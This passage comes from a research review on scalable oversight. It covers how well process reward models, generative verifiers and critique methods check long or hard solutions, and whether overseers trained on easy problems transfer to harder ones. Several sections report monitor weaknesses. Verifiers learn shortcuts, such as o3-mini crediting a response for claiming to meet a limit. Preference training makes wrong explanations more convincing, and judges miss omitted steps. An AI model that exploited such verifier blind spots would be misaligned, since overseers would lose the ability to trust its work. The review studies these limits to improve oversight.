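One remedy is to label prefixes instead of isolated steps. A prefix is everything from the start of a solution to the end of a given step, and Jia and colleagues count it as wrong if it contains any error. In the flawed running example, the first two prefixes are right and the last two are wrong. The prefix ending at 16×2=32 is wrong whether or not that step counts as an error, because it contains an earlier one. The first error is taken to be the last step of the earliest prefix that the model marks as wrong.

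Jia and colleagues train their model without step labels, knowing only whether each final answer is right. They assume that a solution with a wrong answer has at least one wrong prefix, and combine the predicted error probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on into a single prediction for the solution. This is a weighted average, in which prefix t has a weight proportional to

e^(pₜ/α).

Likely errors therefore count for more, especially when α is small. With α=1, predictions of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.65, compared with a plain average of 0.5. Training with the highest prediction instead, a seemingly more natural choice, taught the model to judge only the last prefix, which is enough to predict whether the answer is right.

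The method gave a 7-billion-parameter model an average *ProcessBench* score of 40.2, compared with 38.1 for the next-best method trained on the same solutions. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the scores were 37.6 and 30.9. These gains come from the whole method, not from prefix labels alone. On the hardest problem set, the larger model scored 19.9, below a rival's 25.1.

This kind of averaging can fail on longer solutions. Suppose a solution has a hundred prefixes and the model correctly gives the last two an error probability of 0.9 and the rest 0.1. With α=1, the setting in the main experiments, the combined prediction is only 0.13. Training would then raise the error probabilities of all the prefixes, including the 98 sound ones. Setting α to 0.1 raises the combined prediction to 0.89, but Jia and colleagues note that a very small α leaves other wrong prefixes with too little influence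 on training. Their proof that the method can recover the right labels assumes a maximum number of prefixes and a small enough α, so a setting that works for short solutions may fail for long ones.

Another approach makes the solution easier to check without changing the training. Wu and colleagues have a model condense a long chain of reasoning to its key steps, dropping false starts and repeated calculations, before a verifier looks for the first error. This leaves the verifier less to check, but the model could omit the faulty step from the summary or silently correct it.

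Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NCV*, instead ask more, smaller questions. Their method, which needs no training, splits each step into simple claims and checks them in order, giving the model the problem and the claims it has already accepted. The model answers only "correct" or "incorrect", three times per claim, and the majority decides. Checking stops at the first rejected claim.

Qwen2.5-32B had an average *ProcessBench* score of 45.2 when asked to find the first error in a whole solution, or 49.3 with a vote over eight attempts. One short check per claim gave 54.9, and three checks per claim gave 61.4. The three short checks used an average of 28 output tokens per solution, compared with 1,619 for the eight attempts. The score rose to 69.0 when the model reasoned in writing about each claim.

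The improvement was not uniform. With Llama-3.3-70B, the method averaged 58.0, the same as eight votes on whole solutions. With Qwen2.5-72B on the hardest problems, it located 45% of errors instead of 37%, but it also rejected 27% of correct solutions instead of 9%. Splitting steps into claims creates more judgments, so false rejections could become a serious problem at greater depth. Each question is small, but the model still receives every earlier claim, so it has to find the right earlier result among many more candidates at depth 30 than at depth 3.

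## Written critiques and verifiers that reason before judging

The reward models described so far mostly score a step without writing anything. A generative verifier writes out its checking first, and its verdict depends on what it wrote. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained such models at Google DeepMind using next-token prediction, the usual objective for language models.

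### From a written check to a score

The simplest version writes no explanation. In training, the model sees a problem, a solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and learns to continue with "Yes" or "No". The score is the probability it gives to "Yes":

P("Yes" | problem, solution, question).

Developers add a *rationale* to each training example, a written check of the solution that comes before the yes-or-no question. The model learns to write the rationale and then the verdict. When it judges a new solution, it writes its own rationale, and the solution's score is the probability of "Yes" given that rationale as well. A single rationale may contain a mistake, so Zhang and colleagues sample several, usually 32, and average the probabilities.

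Suppose a verifier detects the error "20−6 = 16" in 24 of 32 rationales and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.02 each time, but misses it in the other eight and gives 0.98. The average is 0.26, whereas a single rationale would have given a score near 0 or 1. Averaging does not help if the verifier misses the error in every rationale.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, two streaming services cost $10 each with a 20% discount, and a proposed solution includes the cost of only one. A classifier trained on the same kind of problem scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier recalculated the price as $16 and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015.

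### What writing could add at greater depth

A classifier built on an ordinary transformer has to produce its output in one pass through a fixed number of layers. A model that generates text can write down intermediate results and read them back, so it can carry out more operations in sequence by writing more.

Writing out its reasoning before judging should help a verifier most when the solution leaves out intermediate values. If the solution gives only an answer, or packs ten operations into one sentence, the verifier has to work through the steps in order. If the solution gives every intermediate value, a classifier could in principle check forty steps in parallel in a single pass, so depth alone would not make it fail.

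*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that when models without special training wrote out their checks of a solution, they often looped or kept trying new ways to check it. One model's accurate checks were typically under 3,000 tokens, while its inaccurate ones were most common at 7,000–8,000. Fine-tuning on 1,000 good checks largely fixed these problems. The trained verifier also made better use of prompts to check again, whereas the untrained model's score fell after 16,000 tokens. But once the trained verifier had rejected one step, it became more likely to reject later ones.

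Models also have trouble following long procedures. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), ten models carried out arithmetic procedures and showed their working. On average, they completed 88.8% of the steps before their first mistake in five-step procedures, but 28.4% in 95-step procedures. Checking a 95-step solution in writing is a similar task, except that the solution supplies the intermediate values, so a mistake in checking one step need not affect the next.

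*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) gave models a correct partial solution and asked for the next part. Their success rate collapsed as compositional complexity increased, except when they could write and run code. Running code may also help a verifier when the steps are formal enough.

### Word lists longer than those in training

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with word lists is still the clearest published test of a generative verifier beyond its training range. The two tasks were joining the last letters of the words in a list and sorting a list alphabetically.

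| | Last letters | Word sorting |
|---|---|---|
| List lengths in training | 2, 3 and 4 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| List length in the test | 6 | 5 |
| Training examples | about 50,000 | about 100,000 |
| What the written check asks | Is each letter the last letter of its word? | Is each neighbouring pair in order? |

Gemma-2B, a small language model, wrote the solutions, and Zhang and colleagues trained another copy of it as the verifier. A single attempt was right about 5% of the time, averaged over the two tasks. Best-of-N with the generative verifier raised this to 45.3%, close to the result with an exact verifier, so most of the remaining failures were problems that Gemma-2B never solved in any of its attempts.

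This is a demanding test because so few of the solutions were right that even a low false acceptance rate would let many wrong ones through. The generative verifier did better than the classifier. Its version that answered "Yes" or "No" without a rationale did about as well as the classifier or slightly better, so the written check accounts for most of the gain.

However, the test lists were only one or two words longer than the longest in training. A program wrote the training rationales, so they contained no mistakes. Nobody can write such a program for most research arguments.

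List length is also a poor substitute for depth, because a longer list only adds checks that don't depend on one another. Checking six last letters means answering six separate questions, and the same is true of comparing neighbouring words in a sorted list. The verifier also ignores the solver's working and compares the final answer directly with the original list, a method that most nested calculations don't allow. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to write a few more checks of a familiar kind, but it doesn't test whether the model can find the right earlier result in a deep solution.

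No later study appears to have trained a generative verifier on shallow problems and tested it on much deeper ones. Zhang and colleagues' verifiers also transferred from school to competition mathematics, but that changes difficulty as well as depth. Khalifa and colleagues tested transfer to other subjects. Their verifier, trained only on mathematics, was better at selecting physics answers and computer programs than a classifier trained on about 90 times as many step labels.

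*MM-CondChain* (2026) varies depth, but it tests existing models that had no special training on shallow problems. The models had to check layers of conditions about an image. Increasing the layers from two to six lowered the scores of three models by 29–33%. A constant success rate of about 91% per layer would produce a similar fall, so the result does not show that models check deeper layers less accurately.

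### What a good rationale contributes

On school mathematics problems, Zhang and colleagues could not generate rationales with a program, so they had a language model write them. Keeping only the rationales that reach the right verdict still leaves some bad ones, because a guess is right half the time. If a model finds the error in 40% of flawed solutions and guesses on the rest, 70% of its rationales reach the right verdict, but three in seven of those are lucky guesses with no real check behind them.

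Zhang and colleagues therefore showed the model writing the rationales a second solution that reached the right answer, so that it could find errors by comparison. The verifier never saw this reference solution. Verifiers trained on these rationales did substantially better than those trained on rationales written without a reference. Using several rationales for each solution also helped, perhaps because their mistakes partly cancelled out. But the method requires knowing which solutions reach the right answer, so it cannot supply training data for problems whose answers supervisors don't know.

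Khalifa and colleagues trained a verifier on written rationales, keeping a rationale only if its verdict on every step matched a human label. This verifier was much better than one trained on every rationale with the right overall verdict, even though the stricter filter left only about half as many examples. With about 8,000 step labels, their 14-billion-parameter verifier outperformed a classifier trained on 712,000 step labels. If a few thousand labels are enough, supervisors could spend their time labeling a small number of deep solutions, which would directly extend human checking to deeper problems.

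### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A verifier that rejects the flawed running example because "5×4 should be 24" gives the right verdict and a wrong critique. Anyone who follows that critique will break a correct step and leave the real error in place. A critique can also be partly right. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a solution divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours. The verifier identifies this error, but only after rejecting the previous step, which correctly added 1.5 hours to the total. Its verdict is right, but it places the first error one step too early.

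When strong models catch a mistake, they usually explain it correctly, at least in short pieces of work. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) examined 1,309 cases in which models correctly flagged faulty hardware code, and 94% of the explanations named the real defect. Weaker models did worse, partly because a reviewer that rejects almost everything catches most faults by accident. Llama 3.3 70B correctly explained only 41% of the faulty modules.

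Training on verdicts alone can make explanations worse. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared models' reasons for preferring one response to another with those of human experts. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose correctly about equally often, but o3-mini's reasons matched the experts' only about half as well. When the task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters, o3 counted the characters, while o3-mini gave one response credit for saying that its advertisements were under the limit.

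Wang and colleagues then trained reward models in two ways:

| Training | Experts' reasons that the model also gave | Reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 18% |
| Reward for the right choice | 21% | 62% |
| Reward for the right choice and good reasons | 37% | 0.05% |

During training, both methods chose the right response about equally often, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the decline in reasoning. On outside benchmarks, the model rewarded for its reasons did better. With 14 billion parameters, it averaged 82.9%, against 76.8% for the other method. However, the models judged preferences rather than proofs, and the measure of reasoning gave no credit for valid reasons that the experts had not listed. Still, the result is a concrete example of the danger described earlier, that a verifier learns a shortcut its labeled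 problems do not expose.

A critique can provide evidence that a bare verdict cannot. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim together with a *witness*, such as a counterexample or a failing test, that lets someone else evaluate the claim. For the critique "20−6 should be 14", the witness is one subtraction, however deep the solution is. A critique that finds no errors has no such witness, so someone has to check the whole solution to confirm it.

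### Explanations that do not help people find errors

People often judge an answer by reading the solver's own explanation. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) define *error verifiability* as how well such an explanation helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. They sort answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether a rater judges it correctly without the explanation. They then measure the rater's accuracy in each group after reading the explanation and average the four results. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5, even if most answers are right.

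In a human study, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw an explanation. The difference is four judgments out of 152, which is too few to show that explanations did harm, but there is no sign that they helped. Models that had to judge immediately improved from 55.0% to 84.8% with an explanation. When they could reason briefly first, they reached 85.0% from the answer alone. Explanations therefore seem to help most when a rater has not worked on the problem, and someone judging a solution too deep to work through may be in the same position.

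Among seven models, the most accurate solvers tended to give the least verifiable explanations, mainly because raters were worse at judging those solvers' wrong answers. Preference training may contribute by making wrong explanations more convincing. Before this training, explanations from one 8-billion-parameter model led raters to reject 72% of the wrong answers they had accepted without an explanation. After it, they rejected 60%.

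An explanation can also lead a weak judge to accept almost any answer. In one test from *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), Qwen3-8B judged answers written by another model. The reported results imply that Qwen3-8B accepted 57% of wrong answers when it saw only the answer, and 91% when it also saw the other model's reasoning. With the reasoning, it also rejected far fewer right answers, but its overall accuracy fell from 54.6% to 41.2%.

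Rewriting explanations in a clearer style did not reliably help Zhu and colleagues' raters. In mathematics, comparing each solution with other attempts at the same problem and adding a warning where they disagreed helped, raising the measure by 0.02 to 0.08. This method needs no labels, so supervisors could use it at any depth. But if most attempts at a deep problem are wrong, correct solutions will also get warnings.

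### Missing steps

Critiques catch wrong statements much more often than missing ones. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) edited explanations of moral judgments about images by removing an important step or adding a contradiction. People reported an error in 39% of the explanations with an omission, 69% of those with a contradiction and 16% of the unedited ones. Six models caught 30–68% of omissions and 70–94% of contradictions.

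The wording of the prompt made a large difference for omissions but little for contradictions. The last two columns below show the results of applying the measured rates to 100 explanations, ten of which have a missing step.

| Prompt | Omissions found | False alarms on sound explanations | Omissions found, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether there is an error | 31% | 20% | 3 | 18 |
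| Lists the types of error | 79% | 20% | 8 | 18 |
| Asks specifically about omissions | 90% | 50% | 9 | 45 |

Listing the types of error was a clear improvement. Asking specifically about omissions found one more, at the cost of 27 more false alarms.

In a separate test, models found omissions in 28% of calls. Repeating the check five times found 42% of the omissions at least once, compared with the 81% expected if the calls had been independent. Averaging over many rationales would therefore leave most of these omissions undetected. Some may have been steps that readers considered too obvious to state, and moral judgments have no exact standard of completeness.

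Models also miss omissions when it is clearer what should be there. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy with lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The best of 14 models scored 71 out of 100, although three models tested on finding inserted lines scored at least 86. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved performance considerably. Fu and colleagues suggest that a transformer's attention mechanism has difficulty with gaps because they contain no text to attend to. Similarly, every judge in *C2-Faith* (2026) gave too much credit to chains of reasoning with deleted middle steps.

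A better remedy is to list what should be present and check for each item. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested models on medical notes with facts removed. Most prompt changes only made the judges more or less suspicious of every note. Listing the facts from the consultation and checking the note for each one worked better, but the best version still found only 37% of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones.

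Omissions could matter more in deeper solutions, but this is an inference because no published experiment appears to have varied depth and omissions together. Longer solutions give a solver more chances to leave something out, just as they give more chances for any other mistake. Solvers may also skip steps more often in long procedures. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, errors such as skipping a step or using the wrong number rose from 22.5% to 36.3% of first errors as procedures got longer. A single gap may also be harder to find in a long solution, since the models Fu and colleagues tested were worse at finding missing lines when fewer were missing and, for poetry, when the text was longer.

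A verifier can find some gaps by asking where each number came from. If a solver goes straight from 5×4=20 to 14×2=28, the 14 has no source. This check would miss the omitted solution x=−5 in the earlier example of a squared expression, because that omission leaves no unexplained number. Fox and colleagues could list the necessary facts from a transcript, but here the verifier has to work out for itself which cases exist. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* instead lets a critic object that missing steps make an answer too hard to check. The solver would then have to supply them, though a critic could raise this objection against almost any solution that leaves out routine steps.

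## What studies of graded difficulty show

The best-known evidence that an overseer can judge problems harder than those it learned from comes from studies that vary a difficulty rating instead of depth. A problem may be rated hard because it requires more knowledge, a trick or more steps, so success or failure on hard problems can't be attributed to depth alone. A trick can even make a solution shallower. To find the last digit of 7^100, a solver can multiply by 7 ninety-nine times, or notice that the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the order 7, 9, 3, 1 and answer 1 because 100 is a multiple of 4.

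The correlation between difficulty and the number of solution steps also varies between datasets. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used the answers of thousands of language models to estimate how difficult each question is for such models. The correlation was 0.49 on the school word problems of GSM8K and −0.08 on 1,324 competition problems from MATH.

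### Choosing among solutions to harder problems

MATH problems range in difficulty from level 1 to level 5. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun and colleagues trained solvers and reward models on levels 1–3 and tested them on all five. Both were versions of Llemma, a mathematics model with 7 or 34 billion parameters that is weak by current standards. The reward models learned from labels on steps and on final answers. The solver wrote up to 1,024 solutions to each problem, the reward model scored them, and a weighted vote chose the answer whose solutions had the highest total score.

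Zhang and colleagues tested their generative verifiers across a larger gap in difficulty. They trained a 9-billion-parameter verifier on GSM8K and had it pick the best of 32 solutions that Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote for each MATH problem.

*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026) comes closest to varying depth. It sorts geometry problems by the number of steps in an annotated solution. Easy problems have one step, medium ones have two or three, and hard ones have at least four, with an average of 5.3. The steps need not form a single chain, so this measures the number of operations, not necessarily depth. Yue and Qu trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier to predict whether a solution's final answer is right, then used its scores to weight a vote over sixteen solutions.

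The table shows the share of test problems that each system answered correctly.

| Test problems | Solver | One attempt | Majority vote | With a verifier trained on easier problems | With a verifier also trained on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, levels 4–5 | Llemma 7B | 6.8% | 19.2% | 24.1% | – |
| MATH, levels 4–5 | Llemma 34B | 10.2% | 26.4% | 32.6% | – |
| MATH, all levels | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 28% | below 44.6% | 44.6% | – |
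| Geometry, four or more steps | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.9% | 42.9% | 46.2% | 53.4% |

Every verifier trained on easier problems helped. The apparent gain depends on the baseline, because a majority vote improves on a single attempt even without a verifier. Zhang and colleagues report a rise from 28% to 44.6% over a single attempt. The geometry verifier trained on easy and medium problems added 10.3 points over a single attempt, but only 3.3 over a majority vote.

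Sun and colleagues found that weighted voting had a larger advantage on hard problems, and concluded that evaluators generalize from easy to hard better than solvers do. Their figures support the first claim only in relative terms. With the 7-billion-parameter models, adding the reward model to majority voting raised accuracy by 4.9 points on hard problems and 6.4 on easy ones. The relative improvement was larger on hard problems, at 26% compared with 11%, because majority voting scored much lower on them to begin with. But the reward model fixed only 6% of majority voting's failures on hard problems, compared with 15% on easy ones.

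Testing the second claim requires a comparison with a reward model trained on all five levels, which the paper's main reranking results don't include. The paper does include the equivalent comparison for solvers, where training only on levels 1–3 lowered accuracy only slightly. On problems from all levels, the 7-billion-parameter solver fine-tuned on levels 1–3 scored 19.8%, against 20.6% for the one fine-tuned on every level. The largest reported gap for fine-tuned solvers giving a single answer was 3.2 points, with the larger model and a second set of training solutions.

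The results also depended heavily on voting. Best-of-N, which selects the solution that the reward model scores highest, did little better than an ordinary majority vote on hard problems. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model and 1,024 solutions, its accuracy was 19.9%, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote. On easy problems it was 55.1%, slightly below the majority vote. A single wrong solution with an undeserved high score can make best-of-N fail, whereas in a vote it has to outweigh all the solutions that agree on the right answer. Best-of-N's weak performance on hard problems is not a sign that the reward model failed to generalize, since it was also weak on easy ones.

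A larger reward model trained on the same easy problems was better at judging the same solutions to hard problems. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with the 34-billion-parameter one raised the smaller solver's accuracy on hard problems from 24.1% to 27.8%. The larger reward model's advantage must have come from what it had already learned or from its capacity to learn more from the same labels.

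Oversight also transferred somewhat in programming. Sun and colleagues trained an outcome reward model on introductory exercises and used it to choose among sixteen programs written by a 34-billion-parameter solver. Using its choice instead of the solver's single most likely answer raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 6% to 10.7%. On competition problems the share rose from 1% to 3%, a difference of only two problems out of a hundred.

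### What a verifier trained on school problems can check

One competition problem in the MATH dataset describes a line by x=8+2t and y=−1+3t and asks for its equation. A solution correctly reaches y=−1+3(x−8)/2, but simplifies this to (3/2)x−23/2 instead of (3/2)x−13. The problem is above school level, but finding the mistake takes only fraction arithmetic. A classifier that Zhang and colleagues had trained on school problems gave the solution a score of 0.827. Their generative verifier computed the −13 and gave the solution 0.438, averaged over 32 written checks. A score this close to one half suggests that many of the checks missed the mistake.

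The verifier also improved results on harder multiple-choice questions, again choosing among 32 solutions.

| Questions | One attempt | Classifier | Generative verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Both verifiers had trained only on school problems, and the classifier achieved most of the gain without writing anything. Writing helped more on the college questions, though by only about three points, and the total gain there was smaller. The generative verifier recovered half of the high-school questions that a single attempt got wrong, compared with 16% in college mathematics and 25% in abstract algebra. Its verifier training covered none of these subjects, so it must have relied on the underlying model's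 existing knowledge of them.

These results could occur even if the harder problems were no deeper. Solutions in GSM8K have up to 11 annotated steps, while the MATH solutions that Fadeeva and colleagues sampled averaged 8.4. The two counts use different definitions of a step, but they give no reason to think that a verifier trained on GSM8K has to check solutions with many more steps in MATH. The subject matter certainly differs between the two datasets.

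### Geometry problems with more steps

Yue and Qu provide the comparison missing from the other studies, since they trained the same kind of verifier with and without hard problems. The verifier trained only on easy and medium problems added 3.3 points to a majority vote on hard problems and 3.6 on easy and medium ones. When Yue and Qu mixed hard problems into the training data, the gain on hard problems rose to 10.5 points. The verifier trained without hard problems therefore missed much of the possible gain on them, even though it helped almost as much there as on easier problems.

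The loss is possible because there was more to gain on hard problems. At least one of the sixteen solutions had the right answer for 146 of the 184 hard problems, but the majority vote chose it for only 79, leaving 67 that a better choice could have solved. The verifier trained on easier problems solved a net 6 more than the majority vote, and the one trained on all levels solved about 19 more. Among easy and medium problems, the majority vote missed 82 that a better choice could have solved, and the verifier trained on those levels solved a net 14 more than the vote did.

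The size of this difference is uncertain, partly because the result for the verifier trained on easier problems comes from a single training run. About half of the problems in the mixed training set were hard, so leaving them out probably also reduced the amount of training data. Yue and Qu don't report a comparison with the amount of data held constant, which would be needed to separate the effects of difficulty and quantity. However, a verifier trained only on hard problems did about as well on hard problems as the mixed one, which suggests that the kind of problem mattered more than the number.

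A larger model did not make up for the missing hard examples. A 32-billion-parameter model with no training as a geometry verifier reached 47.8% on the hard problems, about the same as the small verifier trained on easier ones. After training on all levels, it averaged 57.6%.

Another test shows that a verifier's usefulness can fall even when the number of steps hardly changes. Yue and Qu assembled 441 further hard problems, nearly all of which an existing geometry solver had failed to solve. The annotated solutions to these problems average 5.8 steps, only half a step more than those of the original hard problems, but the starting descriptions contain 18.7 facts on average instead of 14.2. With the same type of solver and the same verifiers trained on all levels, the verifiers' gain over a majority vote fell from 8.3 points to 4.4. The extra half step is unlikely to explain much of this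 drop, but if the study had not reported step counts, a reader could easily have mistaken it for a failure at depth.

Labels based on final answers may also mean something different on hard problems. Yue and Qu, who trained their verifier on such labels, had GPT-5.4 check the reasoning in 195 solutions with right answers to the further hard problems. It found the reasoning supported in only 12. Many of the others assumed an unestablished relation, such as two lines being parallel, or used a theorem without meeting its conditions. About 12% of the rejections may be too strict, because the text did not fully describe the diagram. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked. Right answers to one-step problems probably come from sound reasoning in most cases, so a verifier trained on them could learn to look for sound reasoning and still be a poor judge of which hard answers are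 right.

### Training a solver with rewards from an easy-trained overseer

Sun and colleagues also used their reward models to train solvers by reinforcement learning. A process reward model trained only on levels 1–3 scored solutions to problems of every level, and for levels 4 and 5 its scores were the only reward. They compared this with rewarding correct final answers on easy problems alone, which needs no trained overseer. The table gives their results with the PPO training algorithm for two sets of training data, the first with step labels from people and the second with step labels from sampled continuations.

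| Training of the 7-billion-parameter solver | Easy, first dataset | Hard, first dataset | Easy, second dataset | Hard, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 28.2% | 12.2% | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Reward for right answers to easy problems | 42.0% | 14.1% | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| The same, plus process reward model on all problems | 45.4% | 14.9% | 53.8% | 16.0% |

With the process reward model, accuracy on the two datasets rose by 17.2 and 9.7 points on easy problems, but by only 2.7 and 1.1 points on hard ones. Much of the gain on hard problems came without the reward model. The percentages match a test set with 262 hard problems, so compared with rewarding easy answers alone, adding the reward model and the hard questions raised the number of hard problems solved by two on each dataset, and the number of easy problems solved by eight and seven.

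The result was worse on the second dataset with another algorithm, iterative DPO, which trains the solver to prefer higher-scoring solutions to lower-scoring ones. The solver reached 16.0% on hard problems after training on easy questions only. Adding hard questions scored by the reward model lowered this to 10.7%, well below the 14.9% from fine-tuning alone.

An earlier version of the paper includes results, omitted from the final version, which show that poor reinforcement learning on hard problems is not in itself evidence of a poor overseer. In that version, Sun and colleagues also rewarded solvers for right final answers on all five levels, which amounts to a perfect judge of hard answers. PPO then scored 10.7% on hard problems with the first dataset and 13.4% with the second, both lower than the scores from rewarding only easy answers. These results point to a cause other than the reward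 model's judgment of hard solutions. A solver that is rarely right on hard problems has few successes to learn from, and some of those may be lucky. The results also allow a more favorable view of the process reward model, since PPO did better with its step scores than with rewards for right final answers on all five levels.

In the abstract of the published paper, Sun and colleagues highlight an overall score of 34.0%, reached with human supervision on easy problems only. They compare this with 33.0% for an earlier system trained on every level, a difference of about five problems in 500. Most of the problems solved to reach 34.0% were easy. The researchers also chose the best version of each solver by its accuracy on a separate set of problems from all five levels, so answers to hard problems had some influence on the result.

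### The dispute over solvers

Researchers disagree more openly about whether solvers transfer from easy to hard, and the disagreement matters for overseers because both start from the same pretrained models. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that easy training examples were nearly as good as hard ones. They tested models on hard questions after no training, easy training and hard training, and calculated

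(easy − none) / (hard − none),

where each term is accuracy on the hard questions. A score of 100% means that easy examples helped as much as hard ones. With Llama-2-70B, the score was between 70% and 100% for most tasks and measures of difficulty.

The seven measures of difficulty include school grade, an expert's rating, question length and the number of reasoning steps. In GSM8K, easy problems took two or three steps and hard ones six to eleven, so this comparison is closer to a test of depth than most of the evidence on solvers. The model did well on the hard problems when its prompt contained eight easy examples, but fine-tuning it on 160 easy problems transferred less well. The result that is most plausibly about depth is therefore one of the less consistent ones.

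Kordi and colleagues found much weaker transfer. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. The probability that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ−β))).

Kordi and colleagues estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the answers of more than 4,000 language models per dataset. On their scale, a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly if its ability matches the question's difficulty, and an 88% chance if its ability is two units higher. They then split each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned seven models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Models improved most on groups close to the one they had trained on. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest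 tenth of MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, did well on other easy questions, but its performance fell quickly on questions from the middle of the difficulty range upwards. When the gap in difficulty was large enough, training sometimes left a model worse than before.

Human and model-based measures of difficulty pick out different questions. A long word problem may be hard for a ten-year-old and trivial for a language model, while the reverse may be true of counting the letters in a word. Kordi and colleagues argue that a "hard" set chosen by human standards contains many questions that are easy for models, which would make transfer to it look better than it is. By their own measure, a question is hard if nearly every model gets it wrong, but the answer key to such a question may be wrong. Hase and colleagues found fairly low correlations between their human measures, so a result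 for one kind of difficulty may not hold for another.

The studies also measure different things. Suppose a model scores 40% on hard questions without training, 49% after easy training and 50% after hard training. Hase and colleagues would report that easy training recovered 90% of the gain. Suppose another model starts at 50%, falls to 48% after easy training and reaches 51% after hard training. Kordi and colleagues would report a loss of two points. These results are compatible, and the models in the two studies differ in roughly this way. Hase and colleagues mainly used a model with no instruction training, which had a lot to gain from a few examples of any kind. Kordi and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions, which had less room to improve and more existing ability that further training could damage.

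This fits Hase and colleagues' explanation of their own result. They think easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, because ten school questions cannot teach it college physics. They also found a limit, as scores on college science questions fell from 74% with eighth-grade examples to 57% with third-grade ones. If easy training mostly brings out existing ability, it should help an overseer on deeper problems only as far as the underlying model can already check them.

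Hase and colleagues also argue for training on easy questions because people label them more accurately. In one experiment, they assumed that hard labels were wrong twice as often as easy ones. Once 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard ones were wrong, models trained on easy questions did better on hard questions than models trained on hard ones. A supervisor who labels deep solutions poorly might therefore get better results by labeling shallow ones accurately, even if accurate deep labels would be best.

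### Why some overseers transfer better than others

Verifiers trained on school word problems helped with college algebra, but a geometry verifier trained on problems of up to three steps fell well short on problems averaging five. The size of the jump in difficulty therefore does not explain the results. A better explanation is that an overseer transfers when solutions to hard problems contain the same kinds of mistakes as solutions to easy ones, and when the underlying model has already learned enough to recognize those mistakes.

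The clearest support comes from data science. In *ADAPRA*, Naik, Chari and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 supervise an AI agent that enters machine-learning competitions. The supervisor reads the agent's work, runs its own checks and reports problems while the agent can still fix them. It follows a list of rubrics, such as comparing the first working model with at least one stronger type of model. To write the list, Naik and colleagues had a model compare the agent's better and worse attempts at 38 easy competitions, mostly on tabular data. They then used the same 19 rubrics on 54 hard competitions, including some on images, speech and molecules.

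The rubrics raised the agent's average leaderboard percentile by 6.3 points on hard competitions, from 25.5 to 31.8, and by 6.5 on easy ones, from 60.8 to 67.3. These figures use the best of five attempts at each competition. Averaged over all attempts, the gains were less even: 4.0 points on hard competitions and 7.5 on easy ones.

Naik and colleagues explain the transfer by noting that the failures come more from the agent than from the subject matter. In both easy and hard competitions, the agent's most common faults were trying too few kinds of model and repeating almost identical experiments. In one hard competition, a wrong file path made all 158,538 voice recordings load as silence, so the agent gave them all the same label. The supervisor detected that the predicted probabilities were identical, which requires no knowledge of speech.

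Other mistakes did depend on the subject, and the rubrics from easy competitions missed them. When the supervisor could add rubrics as it worked, the gain grew by 4.3 points on hard competitions but only 1.7 on easy ones. One new rubric required the predicted time until an earthquake to be zero or more. In geometry, too, similar gains on easy and hard problems hid how much more improvement was possible on the hard ones.

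The comparison with trained verifiers is loose because the supervisor was a capable general model that never trained on the easy competitions, so only the list of what to look for had to transfer. When Naik and colleagues replaced this supervisor with DataPRM, a 4-billion-parameter reward model that runs code to check each step, the agent scored 6.2 points lower on easy competitions and 2.4 points lower on hard ones than it did with no supervisor. DataPRM is far smaller than the original supervisor, so this doesn't show that rubrics are better than step scores. But some of the agent's most common faults, such as repeating an experiment, are only visible across many steps, and even a very good verifier could miss them if it judges one step at a time.

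If this explanation is right, how well oversight extends to deeper problems depends on which new mistakes depth makes possible. An overseer trained on short solutions has a good chance of catching a wrong subtraction at any depth, but it will have seen few, if any, steps that use the wrong earlier result. Similarly, Yue and Qu's one-step problems leave little room for a theorem to depend on a relation invented several steps earlier.

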